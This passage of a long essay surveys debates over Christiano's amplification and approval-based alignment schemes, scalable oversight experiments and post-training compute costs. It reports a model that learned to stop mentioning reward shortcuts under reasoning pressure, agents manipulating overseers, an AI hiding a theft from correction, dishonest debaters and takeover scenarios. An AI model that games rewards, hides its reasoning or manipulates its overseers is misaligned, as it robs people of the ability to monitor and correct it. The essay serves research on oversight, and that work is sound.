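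During the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but features of its answers that suggested shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout.

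This small run did not contribute to any released model, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that penalising the reasoning changed what the model wrote. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning. Shah and Farquhar don't rule out all such training, and their team has studied when developers can shape a model's reasoning without making it much harder to read. They also argue that a model can hide less on difficult tasks, because it needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer.

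The result is not a direct test of Christiano's proposal. Google's model could still earn reward by taking a shortcut, so training encouraged it to keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them. In Christiano's version, a thought would earn credit only for Hugh's opinion of that thought, whether or not it led to a well-rated answer. MONA's loan task came closer, since the model's rewriting of each application earned only its own rating. The model did not learn to hide nationality in that task. But the task had just two steps, and the overseer needed to check for only one forbidden topic. A reasoning model may write thousands of steps, and Hugh would have to judge which were good without knowing whether the answer was right.

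## Does a system built from many safe agents stay safe?

Hugh could not check thousands of steps of reasoning alone, so Christiano planned to give him help from copies of the agent he had already trained. Christiano's argument that this loop would stay safe is an induction:

1. The first agent is weak and safe.
2. If an agent is safe, a person working with many copies of it forms a more capable system that is also safe.
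3. If that system is safe, so is the agent that learns to copy it or to earn its approval.

Inexact copying and inner optimizers both threaten the third step. The critics of 2017 and 2018 also challenged the second step, which could fail even if training worked perfectly. Wei Dai doubted that the person was safe to begin with.

In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano explained why he wanted to go in small steps. Before anybody produces an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, he wrote, they can produce one with an IQ of 199, so the best trusted system is never far behind the one in training. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that nobody would get as far as 199, because even the earliest rounds need a learner powerful enough to contain dangerous optimizers. Christiano replied that the first round needs only a subhuman AI like those of the time, so anyone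 who thought even that step was impossible should be willing to make the same claim about existing systems.

### Workers who never see the whole

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique began with a point he expected Christiano to accept, that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He used the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following written rules. Yudkowsky thought the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person didn't. But if the room orders dinner, the person inside can't make it order the dish they like. Similarly, kind people who carry out a program's steps do not make the program kind, because they don't know what it is doing.

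Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a large group of people who each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and asked how it could invent Hessian-free optimization if each worker arrived knowing only arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. Hessian-free optimization trains neural networks using the curvature of the error (how its slope changes as the weights change) without writing out the full table of second derivatives. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to build it.

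He thought the workers would either fail or end up operating a program that did the inventing for them, in which case their good intentions would not influence what the invention was for. A two-hundred-page inspection report is much easier, because Hugh can understand each page and how the pages together support the verdict.

Christiano answered that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thought misalignment came from specific optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. A payroll office in which no clerk sees the whole budget will make mistakes, but nothing in the office is trying to take over the company. That changes if the clerks are unknowingly searching through thousands of schemes for the one managers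 are most likely to approve.

Yudkowsky feared such a search. A large enough group could run a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best, and the solutions might be ways to make the workers signal approval. He did not expect people of below-average intelligence to resist if they had one day to think. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that if they did, his scheme would have achieved nothing.

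It can also happen by accident. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group that first asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behaviour is best according to the answer. Both questions seem harmless, but the second starts a search for whatever scores highest against an imperfect description of the user. If the user might interfere with a high-scoring plan, the search will favour plans that prevent interference. In the comments on a post by Dai, Christiano suggested asking instead what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for finding out more and for being corrected. But Hugh has to know which question is dangerous. Christiano expected this to require theoretical progress on which kinds of optimization cause trouble, and did not think sensible operators would be enough.

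Yudkowsky was right that a system built from safe agents isn't automatically safe. Christiano's plan didn't require automatic safety, as he said, but it did need a way to recognise harmful optimization inside a large group of agents, and nobody had one.

The two men also agreed on what they disagreed about, which Christiano called the "decomposability of cognitive work", meaning whether people can break hard thinking into small pieces that somebody understands. If they can, the workers never need to run a program that nobody understands. Christiano hoped to settle the question by experiment, and believed his method could handle tasks that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization.

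The disagreement has continued since the original debate. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, keeps Christiano's idea of approval but rejects amplification because he thinks it would never produce very powerful AI. He imagines a machine that is meant to invent nanotechnology and is considering a plan involving "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A learned imitation of today's overseer can't rate the plan, because today's overseer doesn't know what the phrase means. One reader replied that the machine must have built the concept from others that were, with luck, closer to what people understand, so training could reward it for explanations that the imitated overseer could follow. Whether this would work is the decomposition question again, since it depends on whether a person can trace every new idea back to familiar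 ones in the time available.

### Go without a winner

Christiano often compared amplification to AlphaGo's training, in which the search is always scored by who wins. Yudkowsky described a version without that check.

Suppose a Go network can run its calculation repeatedly, and its moves get somewhat better each time. A developer trains a second network to immediately produce the moves the first one reaches after 100 repetitions, runs the second for another 200, and trains again. Neither network gets any information about who won a game. If the calculation settles on a mediocre move after 150 repetitions, the developer will get a system that reaches that move very quickly and never finds a better one. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only to the extent that the system being amplified would eventually become very smart on its own.

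Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces, even if each person had only a short time. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* argues that using AlphaGo's kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, but that letting the system "think longer" might, if it in some sense wants to be aligned at the start.

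Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano. But the actual plan limited each worker to a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a month. As Yudkowsky understood it, the plan would also start with agents less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

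Notes can carry results from one day to the next, but a worker with one day can use only what a person can learn in a day. Mathematicians build on strangers' notes only after years of study. Dai argued similarly, in the comments on Taylor's post *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*, that hearing an argument changes people's minds in ways they can't fully write down. A process that discards those changes every ten minutes, or every day, may not reach the conclusions that one person would reach by thinking for a long time.

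### Aligned, but for what?

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2017 that such a system could become unsafe even if every round went as intended. Suppose the first reward, *r*, matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people thought to test. Each agent passes *r* unchanged to the next. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over and create circumstances that nobody tested, in which a high *r* no longer indicates happiness. The agent that trained it fully agrees to this, because both have the same objective.

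Armstrong concluded that it makes little sense to call an agent aligned without saying what it can do. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't control who sends messages. In his 2018 post, he agreed that designers can probably keep each new agent aligned on its predecessor's tasks, as long as it has only its predecessor's options. But the new agent will do harder tasks and have more options, and Armstrong considered it a completely different question whether it would be aligned then.

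Christiano thought it reasonable to question his abstractions and said his whole approach might well break down there. But he argued that the objection fails if "aligned" means that an agent is trying its best to do what people want. If people can clearly see that maximising *r* would make them lose control, an agent that gives *r* to its successor hasn't tried its best. An agent can try its best without knowing everything people want. Christiano told Armstrong that he didn't know what Armstrong really wanted even in everyday matters, but could still try to help him get it.

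Christiano gave the example of an ordinary program that learns from labelled cases. He said that on cases like those it has seen, it is basically trying to do what he wants and will do harm only through incompetence, but on unfamiliar ones it may go catastrophically wrong. Armstrong answered that this risk on unfamiliar cases probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano replied that a machine trained on a perfectly correct reward could fail in the same way, so he treated the risk as a separate problem, the general one of making machine learning reliable. Armstrong didn't accept the separation, because he saw no need for a scheme as complicated as ALBA if nothing was wrong with the reward.

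Another participant found a gap in the takeover scenario. In ALBA, each agent seeks only its next rating, so it plans for the long term only as well as the system that rates it. If the rater doesn't understand a strange new situation, the agent shouldn't be competent there either.

Christiano's definition of "aligned" still works for more powerful agents, because "trying to help" means much the same thing for a clerk as for a prime minister. But many helpful clerks would make bad prime ministers, and the definition can't show that an agent will keep trying to help as its power grows.

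Armstrong also allowed that each round of distillation might add a little noise. Whether the errors build up depends on what later agents do about them. Suppose each round multiplies the existing error by *c* and adds a new error *d*:

e[n+1] = *c* × e[n] + *d*

If *d* is 1, the error never exceeds 2 when *c* is 0.5, but it passes 180 after twenty rounds when *c* is 1.2. Neither Christiano nor Armstrong had a measurement of *c*. Christiano in effect expected it to be below 1, because an agent that only roughly understands what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would want it to understand more accurately. Armstrong compared the process to a random walk through possible minds, guided at each step by imperfect local checks.

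He described two ways the checks themselves could do damage. In the first, Hugh asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as he sees one he likes. Training then favours agents that produce a plan acceptable to him as quickly as possible, and after a few rounds they may be extremely good at manipulating him. In the second, Hugh looks for signs of corruption and so favours agents that don't show any.

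In the second, the problem is Hugh himself, who works on an early agent and doesn't trust the people who will oversee the later, more powerful ones. Perhaps for good reasons, he uses his agents to find out which phrases would persuade those people and what to keep from them. Training copies the whole system, including the manipulation.

Both are examples of the pressures Christiano wanted to keep out, and Armstrong agreed that designers could easily patch them. But he considered it disastrous to rely on patching holes until nobody could find another. He was moderately hopeful that somebody would find a principled way to prevent hidden agents. He worried more about human preferences, which are vague, contradictory and easy to manipulate. An agent that summarises the evidence for Hugh can push him towards almost any decision without saying anything false.

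### People are not safe on every input

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different, and his objection starts there. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on his idea, quotes a description of a person as safe only in that they have passed tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs".

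For example, suppose a game on a very powerful computer accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Dai asked whether the player may switch it off, whether saving the game first would matter, and whether it would still matter if the player never meant to resume. An identical copy might also be running on the same machine. No one's moral instincts developed in situations like this. Leaving the game running isn't safe either, since it could waste resources that might have done more good elsewhere.

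Copying Hugh a thousand times doesn't help if all the copies make the same mistake. *Universality and security amplification* distinguishes this from random failure. If each copy has a destructive urge on one day in a million, and the urges are independent, the chance that at least two of three copies have one on a given day is about three in a trillion. But if a clever argument convinces Hugh to sabotage the work, it will convince every copy that reads it. Christiano called such an input an attack.

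His defence was to make sure that no copy ever reads anything complicated enough to be an attack. A group would break each question into simpler ones until it reached questions too simple to be dangerous. To define "simpler", he imagined picking questions at random by any method that wasn't actively evil. If he would pick question Q with probability µ(Q), then its complexity is

*k*(Q) = −log µ(Q)

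Half the time, he would pick a question by thinking of a bigger one and choosing one of the N smaller questions that come up in answering it. Suppose the small question Q′ comes up in answering Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Then

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

"When did the Spanish flu end?" could come from a question about the causes of an economic slump or one about public health. If N is 16, the small question is simpler than the one it came from as long as more than 32 equally likely questions could have led to it, which means it has to leave out at least about 5 bits of information about the original.

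Christiano also estimated how well people could test the simple questions. Ten people who each tried one every 30 seconds would test about 2 million in a year. If they looked for attacks deliberately, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-informed person, but quite unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰. He was certain that his definition of complexity was not the right one, and he later noted on another post that this way of breaking questions down couldn't work on its own.

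Splitting a task into small pieces also loses knowledge. Dai gave the example of a translator who can translate a French sentence but can't explain every choice. If no worker sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss but hoped the weakened workers could still learn whatever they needed from outside sources.

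Dai then argued that helpfulness is like translation. To help someone while leaving them in control, a person forms a picture of them, works out what the request really means and weighs it against their other wishes. Most people couldn't write down how they do this, so workers who see only fragments will take requests too literally. The dilemma returns if workers learn about people from outside sources. Short exchanges with a person don't convey enough, and in long ones the workers might corrupt the person or learn from someone already corrupted.

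He imagined asking an AI to make some money and having it secretly hack into his bank because it didn't know he would object. Christiano classed this as incompetence. He thought designers could probably avoid it, and that it would not be fatal. It would be a failure of corrigibility only if the AI hid the theft because it expected to be corrected. Christiano considered Dai's argument a reasonable but not decisive objection to his latest thinking.

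On the wider problem of unsafe humans, Christiano pointed out that people have two roles in his scheme. Some train the agent to reason helpfully, and their failings have to be small enough for the training to work. Others are the users whose wishes the agent serves. No training method can replace the users with wiser people, but they could be protected by better institutions and by AI that is good at helping people work out what they want. He supported research on this and thought he and Dai disagreed only mildly about its priority.

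Christiano's answer is sensible about the users. But for the trainers, the scheme needs questions small enough to be safe and large enough to convey understanding, and he had not shown that any size meets both requirements.

### An argument that is hard to check

Jessica Taylor agreed with many of Christiano's intuitions but thought his plan rested on arguments that amplification and informed oversight would plausibly work, and that teams looking for failures would plausibly find them. She had come to believe that such arguments are very often hard to act on, because a researcher who finds a claim plausible usually doesn't understand why it would be true in enough detail to prove it.

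Proving that Christiano's amplification scheme works would require a mathematical model of a person as a thinker with limited time and computing power. Nobody had a model for which the scheme would provably work, and Taylor expected it to be difficult to show that real people fit one. She also noted a mismatch between the systems the scheme aims to align, which learn from feedback, and the people it relies on, who deliberate. Feedback can teach a machine to recognise objects, but a person needs a way of doing philosophy before they can give feedback on it.

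Christiano thought researchers could analyse the scheme in terms of how strongly its parts optimise, without a full theory of limited reasoners. He thought they could aim for an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions, each supported by very good evidence, though he did not expect a formal proof.

Dai doubted that researchers could get such evidence in time. He could imagine trusting a reasoning process because people understood why it was correct, or because it reached the same conclusions as a group of people thinking in ideal conditions. But if the process is an opaque imitation of a human, people can't understand why it is correct. To check it against the ideal group, researchers would need to know what that group would conclude, which they can't find out for philosophical questions. A few rare mismatches might also be enough for a hostile AI to exploit.

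Christiano replied that an aligned AI needs to be competent and to keep people in control while they do their own thinking, but needn't reproduce their final conclusions. He thought experiments could measure competence. These requirements are easier to meet, but Dai suspected that an AI that couldn't work out what he would value after reflection would be incompetent at other things too.

### From copying the group to pleasing it

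The loop can train each new agent in two ways. In imitative amplification, the agent learns to give the answer Hugh would give with help from copies of the agent. In approval-based amplification, it learns to give the answer Hugh would rate highest with the same help. Christiano and Ought, a research group that studied how to divide up reasoning, moved from imitative to approval-based amplification.

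Dai summarised their reasons from a 2019 email conversation. Christiano thought imitation had a big problem once the overseer became too capable for the model to copy, just as the block-stacking robot could not copy the fast human. Suppose Hugh and his helpers write a flawless forty-page proof, but the new agent can manage only a rough outline. If it is trained to imitate them, it may learn to write forty pages that look like the proof. Training it on ratings instead can reward it for a correct outline.

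Dai suggested that the overseer could teach as people teach children, by raising the difficulty and lowering it again when learning stalls. William Saunders, who also took part in the conversation, said one reason for the change was that approval was easier to test with human volunteers, because the experiments needed fewer steps and could use experts who knew the whole argument. He still leaned towards imitation wherever it would work.

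Evan Hubinger thought the change gave up something important. If imitative training worked perfectly, everyone would know that it had produced HCH, Christiano's name for a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. HCH might be slow or make mistakes, but it is made of people, and researchers can reason about what people with careful instructions would do. Hubinger thought HCH was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

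Perfect approval training produces a different tree, in which a model sits between each person and the next and looks for the answer they will rate highest. People's ratings are easy to game, and Hubinger considered this "very much not a safe tree". Hugh could write his own answer first and rate how close the model's answer came to it, which would turn approval back into imitation. Hubinger doubted that this would work, because Hugh would still read the model's answer before rating it, and reading it could change what he thought.

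Dai identified a weakness in his case for HCH. Anyone can make the group safe by telling its members to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so the claim that HCH is aligned means little without an account of how capable it is. Hubinger conceded the point. Saunders worried that on many problems the people in the group would have to search for whatever answer gets the most approval, which would bring back the old danger. He also thought designers could restrict approval-based systems, for example by automatically discarding answers outside a class known to be safe.

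Hubinger was therefore right that imitation has a clear advantage under perfect training, but Christiano's reason for changing was about imperfect training, which is the only kind developers can do.

### Putting decomposition to the test

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described building a training signal for hard problems from the solutions to easier ones. This first trial used five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network. The researchers knew how to solve all five but trained the model as though they didn't, giving it only demonstrations of how to split a problem and combine the answers. It did about as well as a model trained directly on correct solutions. This shows that the training loop can run without being given correct solutions, but simple programs supplied the demonstrations, and the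 researchers knew in advance that the tasks could be split cleanly into parts.

Ought tried it with people and ordinary language. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, but each person saw only one step and never the review. Together they could reject some false claims by finding an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps. That is a poor result for a plan that would need very long chains of steps, although the participants were not trained experts and Ought expected better guidelines to help.

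OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), which Christiano co-authored, applied decomposition to a task that people care about. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then summarised the summaries, until one remained. The people who trained it could judge each step without reading the whole book. Readers who knew the book rated about 5 per cent of the final summaries as highly as a typical human summary. Many others read like lists of events. Each piece could be accurate while the final summary missed what mattered in the story, much as Dai's translation example would suggest.

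By then Christiano had also met a difficulty in related work on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each can challenge any step of the other's argument, and a weaker judge decides between them. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could give a long argument containing a mistake nobody could locate. If one step in a hundred is wrong and all the steps look equally convincing, the honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell the sound argument from the flawed one. This is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's side of the dispute, because the argument can be divided into small steps and still nobody understands why it fails.

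In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offer a partial answer. They study a form of debate in which one side breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that the honest side can win without much more computing power than its opponent, but the proof assumes stability, which roughly means that small errors in those estimates don't change the final answer. Nobody knows how many important questions meet this assumption.

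Debate has worked well when the judge mainly lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read, while two models that had read them argued for different answers and quoted the text. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48 to 76 per cent. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit on such tasks, but mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything and reasoned less well than the debaters. Hessian-free optimization is the second kind of task, since the one-day workers could have all the relevant textbooks and still not understand them in time.

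In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch the deception. They measured how the chance of success depended on the difference in general ability, using a scale like chess ratings. They then calculated what would happen along a whole chain, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

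For a total gap of 400 points, at which the stronger side should win about ten contests in eleven, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0 per cent in finding a backdoor in a program, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The chances fell further for stronger systems. These figures come from fitted curves, because nobody ran such a chain, and they assume that the stronger model is hostile. Christiano hoped that no model in the sequence would become hostile, because the previous overseer would have trained it in small steps and could see into its reasoning. But if one did, these results suggest that its slightly weaker predecessor would often fail to catch it.

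## Would a safe system of this kind cost too much to compete?

A developer who overcame all these dangers could still lose to a rival who ignored them. Christiano and his critics considered four possible disadvantages of a safe system. It might run more slowly, because it consults many copies of itself or checks its own answers. Training it might take more human labour. It might be ready later. It might also lack abilities that a careless developer's system has. For example, a program trained with MONA would probably never learn AlphaGo's Move 37.

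### How slow is too slow?

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in Christiano's scheme. One condition was that the slowdown would be about 20 to 1 rather than a million to 1, the figure that would result from training a million predictors to catch the dishonest ones. He didn't think any project could get far enough ahead of the others to absorb a million to 1 slowdown, short of near-perfect surveillance of the whole world. He separately guessed that the extra difficulties of alignment would add two years. A project could accept that delay and stay ahead only if its lead was longer than two years.

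Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed". But he said that needing the labour of a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker.

The scheme's defender set a stricter limit than its critic, probably because they imagined different races. Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single step big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. Such a project can trade its lead for safety. If its methods are 20 times as efficient as the next best, it can run 20 times slower than it otherwise would and still keep level with its nearest rival. Christiano expected many developers to go on competing, and none of them could make that trade every year. A company that pays $20 for work its rival gets for $1 will lose its customers. Wei Dai similarly described Christiano as trying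 to match unaligned AI, where MIRI hoped to beat it.

In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano argued that no developer can adopt a less efficient method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this within a country, but a country that held back its own industry might fall behind a less prudent one. He thought society would eventually accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but that every further loss would make agreement harder. He also distrusted his own optimism, because researchers can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive but can't easily tell how far short an uncompetitive one falls, and so may persuade themselves that the gap is tolerable.

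He therefore aimed for the share of resources spent on safety to fall towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. If safety spending were the square root of a project's budget, with both measured in millions of dollars, a $100 million project would spend $10 million on safety, or 10 per cent, and a $10 billion project would spend $100 million, or 1 per cent. By contrast, a safety method that slows every system tenfold uses 90 per cent of the computing, however large the system is.

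### Complexity, and rivals that don't learn

Dai thought both Christiano and MIRI were too hopeful about this. Human values are complicated, so an aligned AI will be more complicated than an unaligned one, and therefore more expensive to design, program, maintain and secure. A machine built only to make paperclips has a simple objective. An aligned machine may have a human controller at its core, or a process for working out what people value, and an attacker can target either. Its developers also risk losing those values every time they improve the design. Dai expected no fundamental barrier to competitive aligned AI, but many "messy" reasons why it would take longer and cost more.

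In a reply to another critic that also applies here, Christiano agreed that an aligned system would cost more, but said the extra cost might be 1,000 per cent or 0.1 per cent. He had seen no strong argument that it must grow in proportion to the system, and he guessed that it wouldn't. He admitted that a few obstacles might yet provide grounds for such an argument, including Dai's example of the translator who can't explain every choice.

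Dai's comparison with a paperclip-maker exaggerates the difference in cost, because nobody would buy a paperclip-maker. A careless company also needs a product that understands what its customers want, so it pays for much of the same complexity. It does save the cost of looking for failures that customers wouldn't notice, and Dai's points about security and redesign apply to that saving, but the saving is smaller than he described.

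Jessica Taylor raised a narrower problem in *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano’s research agenda*. She argued that ALBA, the early version of Christiano's loop, could match only rivals whose ability comes from learning. ALBA works for recognising objects, because feedback can teach that. She gave three examples of powerful AI it might be unable to match: a system organised like a human brain and trusted to work without anyone knowing why, one that evolved in a single large simulated world, and one that reasons by rules its designers understand.

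Christiano accepted that AI has other sources of ability, but he thought learning was already the dominant one, which made it the most urgent to deal with and the easiest to study. He also thought it posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. When he tried to analyse something like evolution, he got stuck on the learning involved. Later events support his view that learning is dominant. Today's leading language models get their ability from training, and even their lengthy reasoning before answering is learned.

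### Advice or action

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes a more general case against cautious designs. A "tool AI" only gives people information, the way a map program suggests a route, while an "agent AI" acts. Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a human takes a share *h* of the time a job needs, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

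1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*]

When *h* is a half, the job never becomes more than twice as fast, however good the machine is. Branwen's example was high-frequency trading, where that limit would be crippling. People may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, he wrote that from about 2007 wins increasingly came from human mistakes, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. Customers also mostly want the result, as when someone who asks for directions would usually prefer to get there without driving.

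This argument is weaker against Christiano's designs than against a system that only advises. Arthur loses time only when the stakes are high enough for it to consult the real Hugh, but even rare consultations can slow it considerably. Suppose Arthur decides in a second and Hugh takes an hour. If Arthur must ask about one decision in a thousand, its average time per decision rises to 4.6 seconds. If it must ask about one in a hundred, the average is 37 seconds, which is too slow even by Yudkowsky's standard.

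Branwen's second reason is more relevant to imitation. An agent can use its skill at choosing actions to choose what to study, which examples to learn from and how long to think. An imitator that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't make these choices. An agent can also behave exactly like a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

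In a later note, Branwen wrote that he was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. He took this as a warning that tools can turn into agents. Imitation this good also means that an imitator can have the abilities of an agent, provided its data contain enough agents to copy. One respondent to the essay accepted that agents would be useful but thought prediction on fixed data would still produce most of the capability, because it turns computing power into intelligence so efficiently.

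Yudkowsky's side still makes the economic argument. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

### Hubinger's two tests

By then, "competitive" had several meanings. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divided competitiveness into two kinds. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. The objections about human labour and late arrival mostly concern training, while those about slow running and missing abilities mostly concern performance.

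Hubinger thought imitative amplification would probably be affordable to train for work that is mainly thinking, such as general decision-making, but he didn't expect this for fine motor control. His versions also include a safety check on each model, and training would stall if models were too opaque to pass. The method's performance depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If some problems need an insight that no group of people can reach in steps, the method can't solve them.

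Hubinger was less sure how competitive approval-based amplification would be. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so ratings might teach a model more efficiently than demonstrations do. But a model that learns to game its ratings might also learn to obscure its own workings, which would make it harder to verify as safe. It might outperform an imitator by finding ideas that no human would have had but humans can still recognise as good, or do worse by finding bad ideas that sound convincing. He added that if the bad ideas take years to fail, approval will look more competitive than it is.

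He also pointed out that reinforcement learning in complicated environments could cost far more than language modelling, but if powerful AI requires it, language modelling's lower price is irrelevant.

### How developers divide their training

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training models with small budgets, divides the later stages of training by what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies demonstrations. In preference tuning, it learns to satisfy a judge that has learned what people prefer. The third stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

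Pretraining, which produces the base model, belongs in the same category as training on demonstrations. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that both fit the model to a fixed set of outside data, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own outputs.

Few developers publish what each stage costs. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, did so for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Adding up their figures for processor time by kind of training gives these shares:

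| What the model learns from | Final training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | All Olmo 3 training, including experiments and failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (pretraining to fine-tuning) | 92% | 82% |
| Preferences | 0.05% | 1% |
| Checkable outcomes | 8% | 17% |

These shares exclude the separate supercomputer time used to generate synthetic training data. Some of that data was for the imitation and preference stages, so Olmo 3 was partly imitating the output of other models.

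Processor time is a poor guide to how much each stage matters. Preference tuning takes little because the answers already exist and the model only has to learn which is better. Training on checkable rewards takes more because the model has to write new answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The processors that updated its weights were idle about three-quarters of the time until these answers were ready. This stage was 8 per cent of the training, but it raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning, compared with the models after preference tuning.

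The share of training computation used after pretraining has grown quickly. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million processor-hours, of which only 5,000, or 0.2 per cent, came after pretraining and its extension to longer texts. For a later model, DeepSeek's budget for these final stages was more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost.

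Evidence about the strongest closed models is indirect. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining, followed by a shift towards large amounts of reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all its gains over 18 months came from further training of that model.

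Some companies may now use more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more computing on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, but this is one specialised product. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several leading developers, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that most of its work is now for reinforcement learning, though it has an interest in promoting that market. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* calls the public data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin", so nobody outside the companies can confidently say how the leading models' computing is divided between the two.

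Imitation therefore passed Hubinger's first test easily. It was the affordable way to give a model broad ability, and developers still spend most of their known training budgets on it. It did not pass the second test by itself, since developers still pay for reinforcement learning to get abilities, or at least reliability, that imitation did not provide. Almost all developers still train for approval as a cheap stage that makes models pleasant and useful to talk to.

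But developers mostly train models to imitate text from the internet and, increasingly, the output of other AI systems. DeepSeek-V3 learned to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned from rewards for correct answers. Christiano's argument for the safety of imitation doesn't carry over to such a model, because it relies on the model copying a human.

### The price of rating every step

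Having people rate every step of an agent's work would take an enormous amount of labour. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's large reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens, or roughly 14 billion words. At 250 words a minute, just reading them would take 935,000 hours, or nearly 470 years of full-time work, and would cost $28 million at $30 an hour. The computing for the same stage would cost about $190,000 at $2 per processor-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own training.

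Arthur was always supposed to learn from a sample of Hugh's ratings rather than from a rating of every passage. Reading one passage in a thousand would cost about $28,000. Whether this solves the labour problem depends on whether a model trained on those ratings can be trusted to judge the other 999.

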